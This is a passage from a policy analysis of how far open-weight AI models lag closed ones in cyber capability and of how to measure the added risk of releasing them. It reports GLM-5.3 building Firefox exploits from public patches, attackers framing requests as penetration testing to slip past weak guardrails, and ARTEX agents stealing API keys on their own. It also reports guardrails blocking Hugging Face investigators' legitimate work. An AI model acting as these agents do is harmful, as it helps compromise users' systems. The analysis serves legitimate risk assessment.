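| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Not named | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are closer than they seem. Epoch AI appears to have counted back from October, when it published, to March and April, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement to GPT-5.4's release gives about five months, fairly close to CAISI's four. The best open model falls another month behind each month until a better one replaces it. The estimated lag will therefore be shorter just after a big open release than just before the next one.

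The lag also depends on the kind of task. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short, well-defined problems. But GLM-5.2 completed none of the long scenarios, where those closed models did better. Irregular attributes this more to difficulty sustaining an attack over many dependent steps than to weak technique. Short tasks therefore tend to make the lag look shorter. Real intrusions are usually long, though a person can do the planning and give the model one piece at a time.

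Some tests are poor at detecting a lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, while Mythos Preview scored 95%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Private tests are useful because a developer can't have trained on them, even by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote itself.

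People also disagree about which closed models to count. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, saw a case for a lag of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release dates and ignoring Mythos. Few people could use Mythos, so leaving it out makes sense for someone choosing a product, but less sense for measuring the defenders' head start, which began when the first defenders got access.

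Months also don't show how much less able the open model is. One way to measure ability is by the length of the tasks a model can do, in hours of an expert's time. If that length doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, Help Net Security reported. With that figure, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. Open models can thus keep the same distance in time while falling further behind in ability.

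The security firm Lyptus Research used task lengths to estimate the lag at 5.7 months, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported in April 2026. It estimated that the length of tasks models can do also doubles every 5.7 months, so open models could do tasks about half as long as closed models could. Raising GPT-5.3-Codex's token budget from two million to ten million made a bigger difference, increasing the length of tasks it could do from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, or about ten months of progress at that rate. An attacker with a cheap open model might make up part of the lag by letting it work for longer. AISI's results suggest limits to this, because raising the budget to 50 million tokens per task didn't change which closed models the open ones matched.

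### What keeps the lag short

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed cause. It spares a developer much of the trial and error of finding good solutions and requires only a customer's access to the stronger model. The developer can't begin until that model is available, so a developer relying on distillation alone trails by at least the time needed to collect the answers, train on them and test the result.

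A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Kimi K3's results are roughly consistent with that claim, since it made partial progress on many flaws but completed an exploit for none. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation, but a developer that had trained less on exploits might get the same result.

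Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. GLM-5.3 is a stronger counterexample. It nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Z.ai could hardly have copied that model in bulk because Anthropic had limited access to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 may still have learned from other models. Thezvi assumes that Z.ai distilled its predecessor, GLM-5.2, from Claude.

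Developers can also catch up without distillation. Researchers publish training methods, and companies publish software for applying them. Any laboratory can measure its progress with ExploitBench, which comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Once a closed developer announces that a model can build exploits, its rivals know that the goal is within reach. They may not need to aim at it, because hacking skill tends to come with programming skill, as Z.ai reported of GLM-5.3. Blocking distillation would therefore probably lengthen the lag but not make it permanent.

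### What could lengthen it

Some developers of open models have begun to limit their models' hacking ability. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. It said it had removed cyber-related data and practice tasks from the training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction was modest, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Someone with enough money could also try to train the missing skills back in.

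Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could still publish weights that match the cyber capabilities of existing closed models, so the delay between closed and open release might be short.

Governments may also intervene. That October, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and its effect on the lag would depend on whether the final rules cover general-purpose models that are good at hacking. Most leading open models are Chinese, so a broad rule could matter more than anything the American or British governments do.

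Closed developers can also help extend defenders' head start by making distillation harder or by limiting their strongest models to a small group for longer. Limiting access only helps if the group includes enough defenders. Even then, the head start can end before any open model catches up if another company sells an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards.

### A browser and a factory

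How much a delay is worth depends on how fast people can repair things. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in month 0, and an open model can find it in month 4. Let F be the time defenders need to find the flaw and write a fix, U the further time before a particular machine installs it, and L the lag. The machine is then open to attack with the open model for

F + U − L

months, or not at all if the result is below zero.

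Suppose a browser flaw takes two weeks to fix and the fix reaches users a week later. Their machines are safe after three weeks, more than three months before the open model can find the flaw, and a one-month lag would have been enough.

Suppose the manufacturer of a controller used in factories or waterworks needs three months to write and test a fix, and each plant installs it at its yearly shutdown, with the shutdowns spread evenly over the next 12 months. In month 4, only one plant in 12 has the fix. The last plant gets it in month 15, after 11 months of exposure, and the average exposure is about five months. With a lag of seven months, the average would be 2.7 months, and with no lag it would be nine. The repair times are assumptions, but the threat is plausible. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten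 attempts.

An extra month of lag therefore helps most of the plants but not the browser. It does little for equipment that nobody ever updates, because attacks on it start a month later.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

This calculation assumes that the attacker's model has to find the flaw by itself, but often a published fix shows which lines of code were wrong. Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code.

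By autumn an open model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox during the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Firefox's code is public, so its fixes are visible before they ship. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version came out and allowed it up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each time it produced a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

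Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay an amount in between. The six successes were not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also used the same second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that better prompts or a better model would fail too.

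The study changes the browser example, because an open model that can read fixes already exists and the lag no longer delays attackers. Firefox now ships an update every week, so if a fix becomes public the day after one update, users wait six days for the next. If the model needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has four days to use it, and longer against people who are slow to update. In the factory example, if an open model can also read the controller's fix, attacks can begin when the fix comes out in month 3. The average plant then takes six months to install it. Epoch AI has not tested open models on software whose source code is secret, but it expects the threat to grow as the models improve.

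Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, getting them to users faster, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could chain the flaws they repair. The first is awkward for a project that develops its code in public. None of them helps much at a plant that has to wait for its yearly shutdown to install fixes.

The value of the head start also depends on the patch gap. A defender who uses a closed model to find a flaw eventually has to publish a fix, which attackers can study to target any machine that hasn't installed it. Finding 10,000 flaws early is clearly useful for software that updates itself within days. The benefit is less certain for equipment that is updated slowly, unless operators get the fix, or some other protection, before the fix becomes public.

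### Whether the head start mattered

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted in early autumn that the delay had been worth much. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and little seemed to have changed, so Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. Lambert expected that such a release would have sped up existing trouble and led to more security incidents, but not to a new kind of disaster. After a wave of serious flaws and reported hacks in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it.

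Lambert's best point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page and then do something profitable with the stolen files. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By August, defenders had been able to use a model of about the same strength to repair software for more than four months. The calm could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, that the repairs worked, or that attackers needed more than a month to learn to use the new model.

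Glasswing's count of 10,000 flaws doesn't show what the delay is worth either, because it counts discoveries, and a flaw stops being useful to attackers only when people install the fix. Some of the flaws may also be ones no attacker would have found or bothered with. Better evidence would be the share of those flaws that owners had fixed by the end of August, broken down by type of equipment.

The cyber results don't carry over to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and repair times in the two fields are very different. If a defence against a biological attack takes years, as Amodei fears, a lead of four to seven months would cover only a small part of that time.

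## Measuring the risk that one release adds

A release's marginal risk is the additional harm people do because a developer published that particular model. Measurements of capability lag don't capture this risk, because they only show when open models reach a given level of skill. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that most research warning about open models had not measured marginal risk, and their critique is still the main analytical challenge to the argument that open models are riskier.

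### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what obstacles they already face. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse.

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models.
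3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws or controls on materials.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences, compared with older technology or closed models.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team tried this on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The first misuse was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had done this for years with Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images. Open image models still added considerable risk, because someone could fine-tune a model on a particular person and pass it to people who had no technical skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops, so the remaining defences were mostly legal penalties and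 the removal of images and specialised models from websites.

The other was searching software for flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools first. Closed models could help attackers too. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found a recently discovered flaw in code the team showed them, and asking a model to check code isn't obviously misuse. The team knew of no attackers who had successfully automated the search with an open model, and judged the marginal risk low.

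That second judgement is now out of date. It relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but by autumn 2026 GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Because the team wrote the assumption down, as step 6 requires, it is easy to see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

### What the 2024 review found, and what came later

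Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, by how fully they covered each step.

| Misuse and year of study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails, 2023 | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Cyberattacks, 2023 | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
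| Disinformation, 2023 | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons, 2023 | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams, 2019 | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Intimate images without consent, 2023 | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material, 2023 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

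Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered everything. Its researchers found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined, which gave them a baseline. They also traced most of the generated images to the open Stable Diffusion models and discussed why watermarks and other defences would fall short.

Four of the seven papers gave no evidence of added risk. The biology paper, for example, did not compare a model's help with what a person could find online. The cyberattack paper, by Seger and colleagues, is the classic statement of the whole argument, but the review scored only its claims about cyberattacks.

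The review also has limits. It covered one paper per topic, and some of those papers were not designed to compare open models with anything. Several of the reviewers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The reviewers said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish a marginal risk by itself.

Later work is better but still incomplete. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to perform harmful tasks. They specified the attacker's skills and budget, compared the result with open and closed rivals, and listed many of their assumptions, which covers steps 1, 4 and 6 fairly well. They said much less about how often people attempt such attacks, or about the laws, controls and institutions that stop them. Because they compared models only with other models, their study measures added capability but does not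 estimate the added harm. The British and American government tests of capability lag have the same gap.

Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Zhang found that developers often don't make clear which attackers they have in mind, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear how much risk open models add relative to closed ones. The 2024 complaint is therefore still largely valid, and it applies equally to people who say that the added risk is small.

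### The idea as a formula

The six steps contain no mathematics, but the quantity they aim at is simple enough to write down. Let M be the harm that a release adds in a year. Then

M = Σᵢ [Nᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ) × Hᵢ] − D.

Σᵢ means adding up the bracket for every group of attackers i. Nᵢ is the number of people or teams in group i who would attempt the harm. The chance that one of them succeeds during the year is aᵢ with the release and bᵢ without it (the baseline). Hᵢ is the average harm of one success. D is the harm that defenders avert only because of the release.

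Suppose the baseline is the same model offered as a closed service, and everyone whom the safeguards don't stop succeeds. Then a is 1 − o and b is 1 − c, so a − b is c − o, which gives the earlier inequality, N × (c − o) × H > D. The new formula also allows other baselines and treats novices, gangs and states separately.

D includes only averted harm, not other benefits such as cheaper software and medical research, so a release with a positive M may still be worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warned that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

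The baseline can change the answer completely. In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 novices would each do $100,000 of damage if successful, and 200 criminal gangs would each do $1 million.

| Invented figures, per year | Baseline: no such model | Baseline: a similar open model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's chance of success, without and with the release | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.45%, 0.5% |
| Harm added through novices | $4 million | $0.5 million |
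| Gang's chance of success, without and with the release | 10%, 20% | 19%, 20% |
| Harm added through gangs | $20 million | $2 million |
| Harm averted by defenders (D) | $15 million | $4 million |
| Net harm added (M) | +$9 million | −$1.5 million |

If no similar model exists, the release raises a novice's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, which adds $4 million of harm (10,000 × 0.004 × $100,000). The same method gives the other entries. In total, the release causes $9 million of net harm if no similar model exists, but prevents $1.5 million of harm if one is already out.

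The sign changes here because the earlier model had helped attackers more than defenders. Perhaps its licence forbade commercial use, and security companies obeyed the licence while the gangs ignored it. If the earlier model had helped both sides equally, D would have fallen to about $1.6 million and M would still be positive, at about $0.9 million. So having a similar model already available makes a release matter less, but doesn't by itself make the release beneficial.

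### The American review of July 2024

The most prominent government use of marginal risk is in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden commissioned in an executive order in October 2023. NTIA received 332 public comments. Despite their quite different interests, Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all wanted it to consider marginal risk.

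NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of its report, sets a demanding test for added risk. The risk from open weights must exceed the risk from closed models, from weights already in circulation, and from other technology, such as search engines. NTIA found the evidence too weak to show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict weights for the time being.

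To monitor each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider acting, but NTIA thought restrictions on weights should require significant evidence. Other responses might work better. For example, if a model could help someone build a weapon, the government might control the physical materials instead.

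Restricting a capability works best before it appears in an open model, but evidence of harm may come only afterwards. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning, by auditing the best ones and tracking how long open models took to catch up. It called this lag the "policymaking runway".

The warning came with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed less than five months later, which left governments little time to gather evidence and write a rule. An American rule would also have had little effect on a Chinese developer, and NTIA had acknowledged that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement. NTIA's advice against immediate restriction was reasonable for the models of July 2024, but it is of little use in deciding what to do with today's models, because it always depended on what the monitoring would find.

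### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

A year after NTIA's report, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that, beyond its usual tests, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach its "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no, and published the weights.

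It makes sense to test a model both against other open models and against a fixed level of danger. A very dangerous model would pass the first test if an equally dangerous one were already public, but it would still fail the second. A model might also be the best open one at some biological task and still be far too weak to matter.

Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. Their baselines could have made that amount look larger or smaller than it was. They did not fine-tune the rival open models for harmful use, which exaggerated the advantage of gpt-oss over them. They also used o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what someone could get from it by jailbreaking. An attacker facing the real service would probably have got less, so this baseline made gpt-oss seem to add less than it did.

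METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiments before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compares with other models, but they have to trust OpenAI's claim that it fell below "High".

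### Small steps from a moving baseline

A series of releases can each look acceptable while the total risk grows. Let x₀ be the expected yearly harm before the first release and xₙ the harm after n of them. If every developer measures its model against the world as it finds it, the increments add up to the whole change:

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀.

So the measurements don't leave out any harm, but judging each increment separately can allow a large total. If developers accept any release that adds no more than $2 million of harm a year, 30 releases can add $60 million a year without anyone breaking the rule.

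Each developer can also cite the previous developer's release. Özcan and colleagues objected to the gpt-oss decision on these grounds, calling its basis a moving target and adding that nobody outside OpenAI had oversight of it. They noted that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The objection is a fair criticism of OpenAI's comparison with other open models, but less so of the "High" test, because that level shouldn't rise when a rival releases a model. But OpenAI defines "High" in biology partly by how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do without it, so the level will stay fixed only if the company keeps the same baseline for what novices can already do.

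A developer can even cite a release that hasn't happened yet to argue that its own adds little risk. Suppose two companies each hold an unpublished model like the one in the example, and each expects the other to publish in four months. Each can reason that publishing now would only bring the harm forward, adding $3 million in total rather than $9 million every year. If both reason this way, both publish, although neither model would have been available if both had held back. Each company's estimate may be correct given what it expects of the other, so more careful measurement won't solve the problem, and they would need a common rule.

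One remedy is to also measure the total increase from a fixed date, xₙ − x₀, and set a cumulative threshold for it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capability has changed what they can safely release. They also tie the acceptable level to how much harm society can absorb, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, would raise that level.

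A cumulative threshold is a poor basis for singling out one developer, though, because the release that crosses it may add almost no risk, and blocking that release would then leave nearly all the accumulated risk in place. The threshold is more useful as a signal that governments should strengthen defences and that every developer's next model needs closer scrutiny.

The other remedy is to test open and closed models alike. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another company would judge it too dangerous to release. Common tests would make that harder. They would also cover closed services with weak safeguards, which a developer of open models could otherwise cite as proof that its own release adds no risk.

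Developers can run the same tests on open and closed models but set different pass marks. Tse and colleagues argue for a lower danger threshold for open weights, because the developer can't add safeguards later and has to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. Their position is notable because Z.ai co-wrote the framework.

### Harms too rare to count

Records of past harm are of little use for estimating the risk of the worst cases. Suppose a model creates a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without an attack. Özcan and colleagues warn against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. They are nearly right about harms this rare, since ten years without an attack would be almost as likely if the true risk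 were ten times higher or lower. But their warning is too strict for common harms, because a few years of decent records would probably show whether open models had made some kind of fraud ten times as frequent.

Rare harms can also outweigh everything else in the formula, and their probabilities are too small for anyone to measure. In the baseline where a similar open model exists, the release prevents $1.5 million of harm. Suppose there are also ten people who want to cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the release raises each one's chance of success by one in ten million, it adds $1 million of expected harm and is still slightly beneficial. If it raises each one's chance by one in 100,000, it adds $100 million, and the harm from novices and gangs hardly affects the total.

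Researchers can measure some of the steps toward a disaster. In an uplift study, they give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how well each does a relevant task. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. The models in those studies were much weaker than current ones.

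Reassuring results are also harder to interpret than alarming ones. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

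Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to do when evidence is missing. NTIA would restrict weights only if there is significant evidence of risk, while Özcan and colleagues would release a model openly only if there is credible evidence that its developer and others can manage the risks. If tests are inconclusive, a developer could release the weights under NTIA's rule but not under theirs.

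When a disaster is plausible, there is reason to lean towards caution, because a developer who waits can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. In the meantime, though, defenders and researchers go without the model. Waiting also achieves much less if a rival is about to publish something similar.

### One release, or two forms of one model

The baseline in the formula can be a closed service, so an analysis of what one release adds can also address the original argument, which compares an open model with the same model kept closed. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for this baseline, provided that analysts examine how well the service's safeguards work and don't assume that closed is safer.

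In the example, suppose nothing similar exists and the developer could offer the model as a service. The service's controls would limit a novice's chance of success to 0.2% and a gang's to 15%. Compared with the service, publishing the weights would add $3 million of harm through novices and $10 million through gangs. Defenders could use the service too, so public weights would prevent only another $3 million of harm. Publication would therefore be worse than the service by $10 million a year, which is consistent with the original argument.

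If a similar open model is already available, the controls on a closed model's service achieve very little. The argument from free modification and lost control is therefore strongest when a developer is about to publish a model much more capable than every other open one.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and give standard evaluations to those that only match them. A model that matched the best closed models but was far ahead of all other open ones would then get only the standard evaluations, although its release could add a great deal of risk. GLM-5.3 came close to being such a model in its ability to build exploits.

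## Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

Publishing a model's weights gives them to defenders as well as attackers. The harm that defenders prevent only because the weights are public, D, depends on the kind of misuse. A bank's security team can defend it with the same model its attackers use, but an image generator doesn't help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

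*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry dated 24 July, argues that defenders gain from openness. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Google and OpenAI signed later.

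The signatories more or less accepted premises (1) and (2). They wrote that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they rejected the conclusion that governments should prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argued that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, which might be breached or go wrong without outsiders noticing.

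Amodei replied three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. But in Anthropic's statement he denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that open models run on, and many other signatories rent out computers or build products on free models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics of the closed developers, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, think closer scrutiny of open models could end in regulatory capture, where safety rules mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. Neither the letter nor the reply measures whether attackers or defenders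 gain more, and both sides' financial interests are another reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

| Harm | Who defends | What they could use the weights for | How fast a defence spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Anyone who writes software or runs a network | Finding flaws, investigating break-ins | Days for a browser, a year or more for some factories |
| Biological weapons | Health agencies, laboratories, vaccine makers | Research | Months to years |
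| Sexual abuse imagery | Police, websites, charities | Training detectors | Copies of an image may circulate indefinitely |

### The rise in cyberattacks since September

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses. The programs were designed for penetration testing, which security teams do with the network owner's permission. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some of the attacks took services offline or breached systems.

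The agents mostly used old methods, looking for default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar easy openings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains. But in the NCSC's view, attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost.

Some of the clearest figures come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives the number of reports for each month, which can be converted to a daily rate.

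| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

A fivefold jump from one month to the next is much too large to be chance, but these are counts of reports, not attacks. *Double Trouble*, an article on the website Nippon.com, points out that a break-in at one cloud provider can affect many of its customers. Each customer may then file a report, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less. The article adds that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, but this is an impression rather than a count. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

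The FBI described the same trend on 13 November in an alert about ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that attackers had been using since at least August. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and people with very little technical skill could run several intrusions at once. One campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

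Another campaign involved more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes clear that this figure counts attempted sign-ins, though some reports treated all the customers as breached. On 5 December the FBI warned more broadly that it had recorded AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure, government agencies and law enforcement since October, according to Report's *FBI warns hackers increasingly use AI to target governments and companies* (2026).

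### How much of the rise is due to open weights

There is only weak evidence connecting the rise in attacks that began in September to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Attackers don't need a model that can build new exploits to try leaked passwords. On the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined, the most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and far from the most capable. The FBI attributed their popularity to a balance of ability and price, and to a lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

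The popularity of DeepSeek's models also doesn't show that attackers needed the weights. ARTEX contains no model of its own and connects to outside providers. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access through its own service. An attacker who used that service would have depended on a company that could see the requests and block the account, so weak safeguards would be to blame rather than public weights. Attackers running a copy on their own machines would be a much better example of lost control.

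The NCSC named two sources of models, cheap open ones and illegal resellers of access to AI services. The trade in stolen access is large. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers have described services that collect and resell stolen keys to AI models. One, called Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable lawful subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

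Amazon found attackers who financed themselves this way. For about a month, their ARTEX agents searched the internet for badly protected AI applications, stole their API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool used for more searching. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that Amazon learned this because the agents sent records of their activity to decoy systems it had set up.

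If open models met every need, there would be less reason to steal access to closed ones. Some thieves only want free computing, but Jet Night's customers are paying for what they believe are the best models. They also put up with outages that a private copy of an open model wouldn't have. Jet Night has announced several, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled the keys.

Let s be the share of attacks that use open models, and f the share of those that would have gone ahead without public weights, for instance with a stolen key or through a weakly guarded service. Open weights then account for

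s × (1 − f)

of all attacks. If open models were behind 80% of attacks and half of those would have happened anyway, open weights would account for 40%. Nobody has measured either share. The FBI's alert suggests that s is high among ARTEX users, and the trade in stolen keys suggests that f is well above zero.

Evidence from before the autumn points the same way. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the groups favoured DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful, cheap to run, easy to customise and weakly guarded. They also wanted Western models, but getting round those models' safeguards took much more effort. This gives some support to premise (3), but the researchers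 could not always tell which model a group had used, and the groups might have stepped up their attacks for other reasons. The researchers had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which they thought too expensive for hackers to run.

The same article describes how a Chinese company that sells hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The attackers wanted help decrypting a database of messages they had copied from an employee's computer. OpenAI could at least have investigated the account. Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by how well they organise AI agents to carry out an attack, rather than by technical skill. A program like ARTEX does much of that organising for them. Its author removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies were still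 spreading in November, so software that contains no model can be as hard to recall as model weights.

### What defenders have gained

The break-in at Hugging Face is still the best example of a defender needing an open model. CBS News reported that the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the investigators' reverse engineering. An investigator asks many of the same questions as an intruder, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other. The delay also matters more to the investigator, who is dealing with a break-in, than to an intruder, who can try again later.

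Trusted access could in principle solve this, and Anthropic could have verified a company as well known as Hugging Face. A school or a small hospital would have a harder time proving its identity in the middle of an attack. It would also have to apply to a company that may not serve its country, or that has switched the model off. Defenders need no permission to use an open model already installed on their own computers, so open models do contribute to D. But the model doesn't have to be the most capable one. The models that Hugging Face used were good enough, and defenders already have them whether or not anyone publishes a stronger one.

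Defenders can also use open models to look for flaws. For example, Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 led Mozilla to repair a previously unpublished flaw. The researchers called the work a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do, and their requests triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai. The lack of resistance that made the research easy would also make a real attack easy. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

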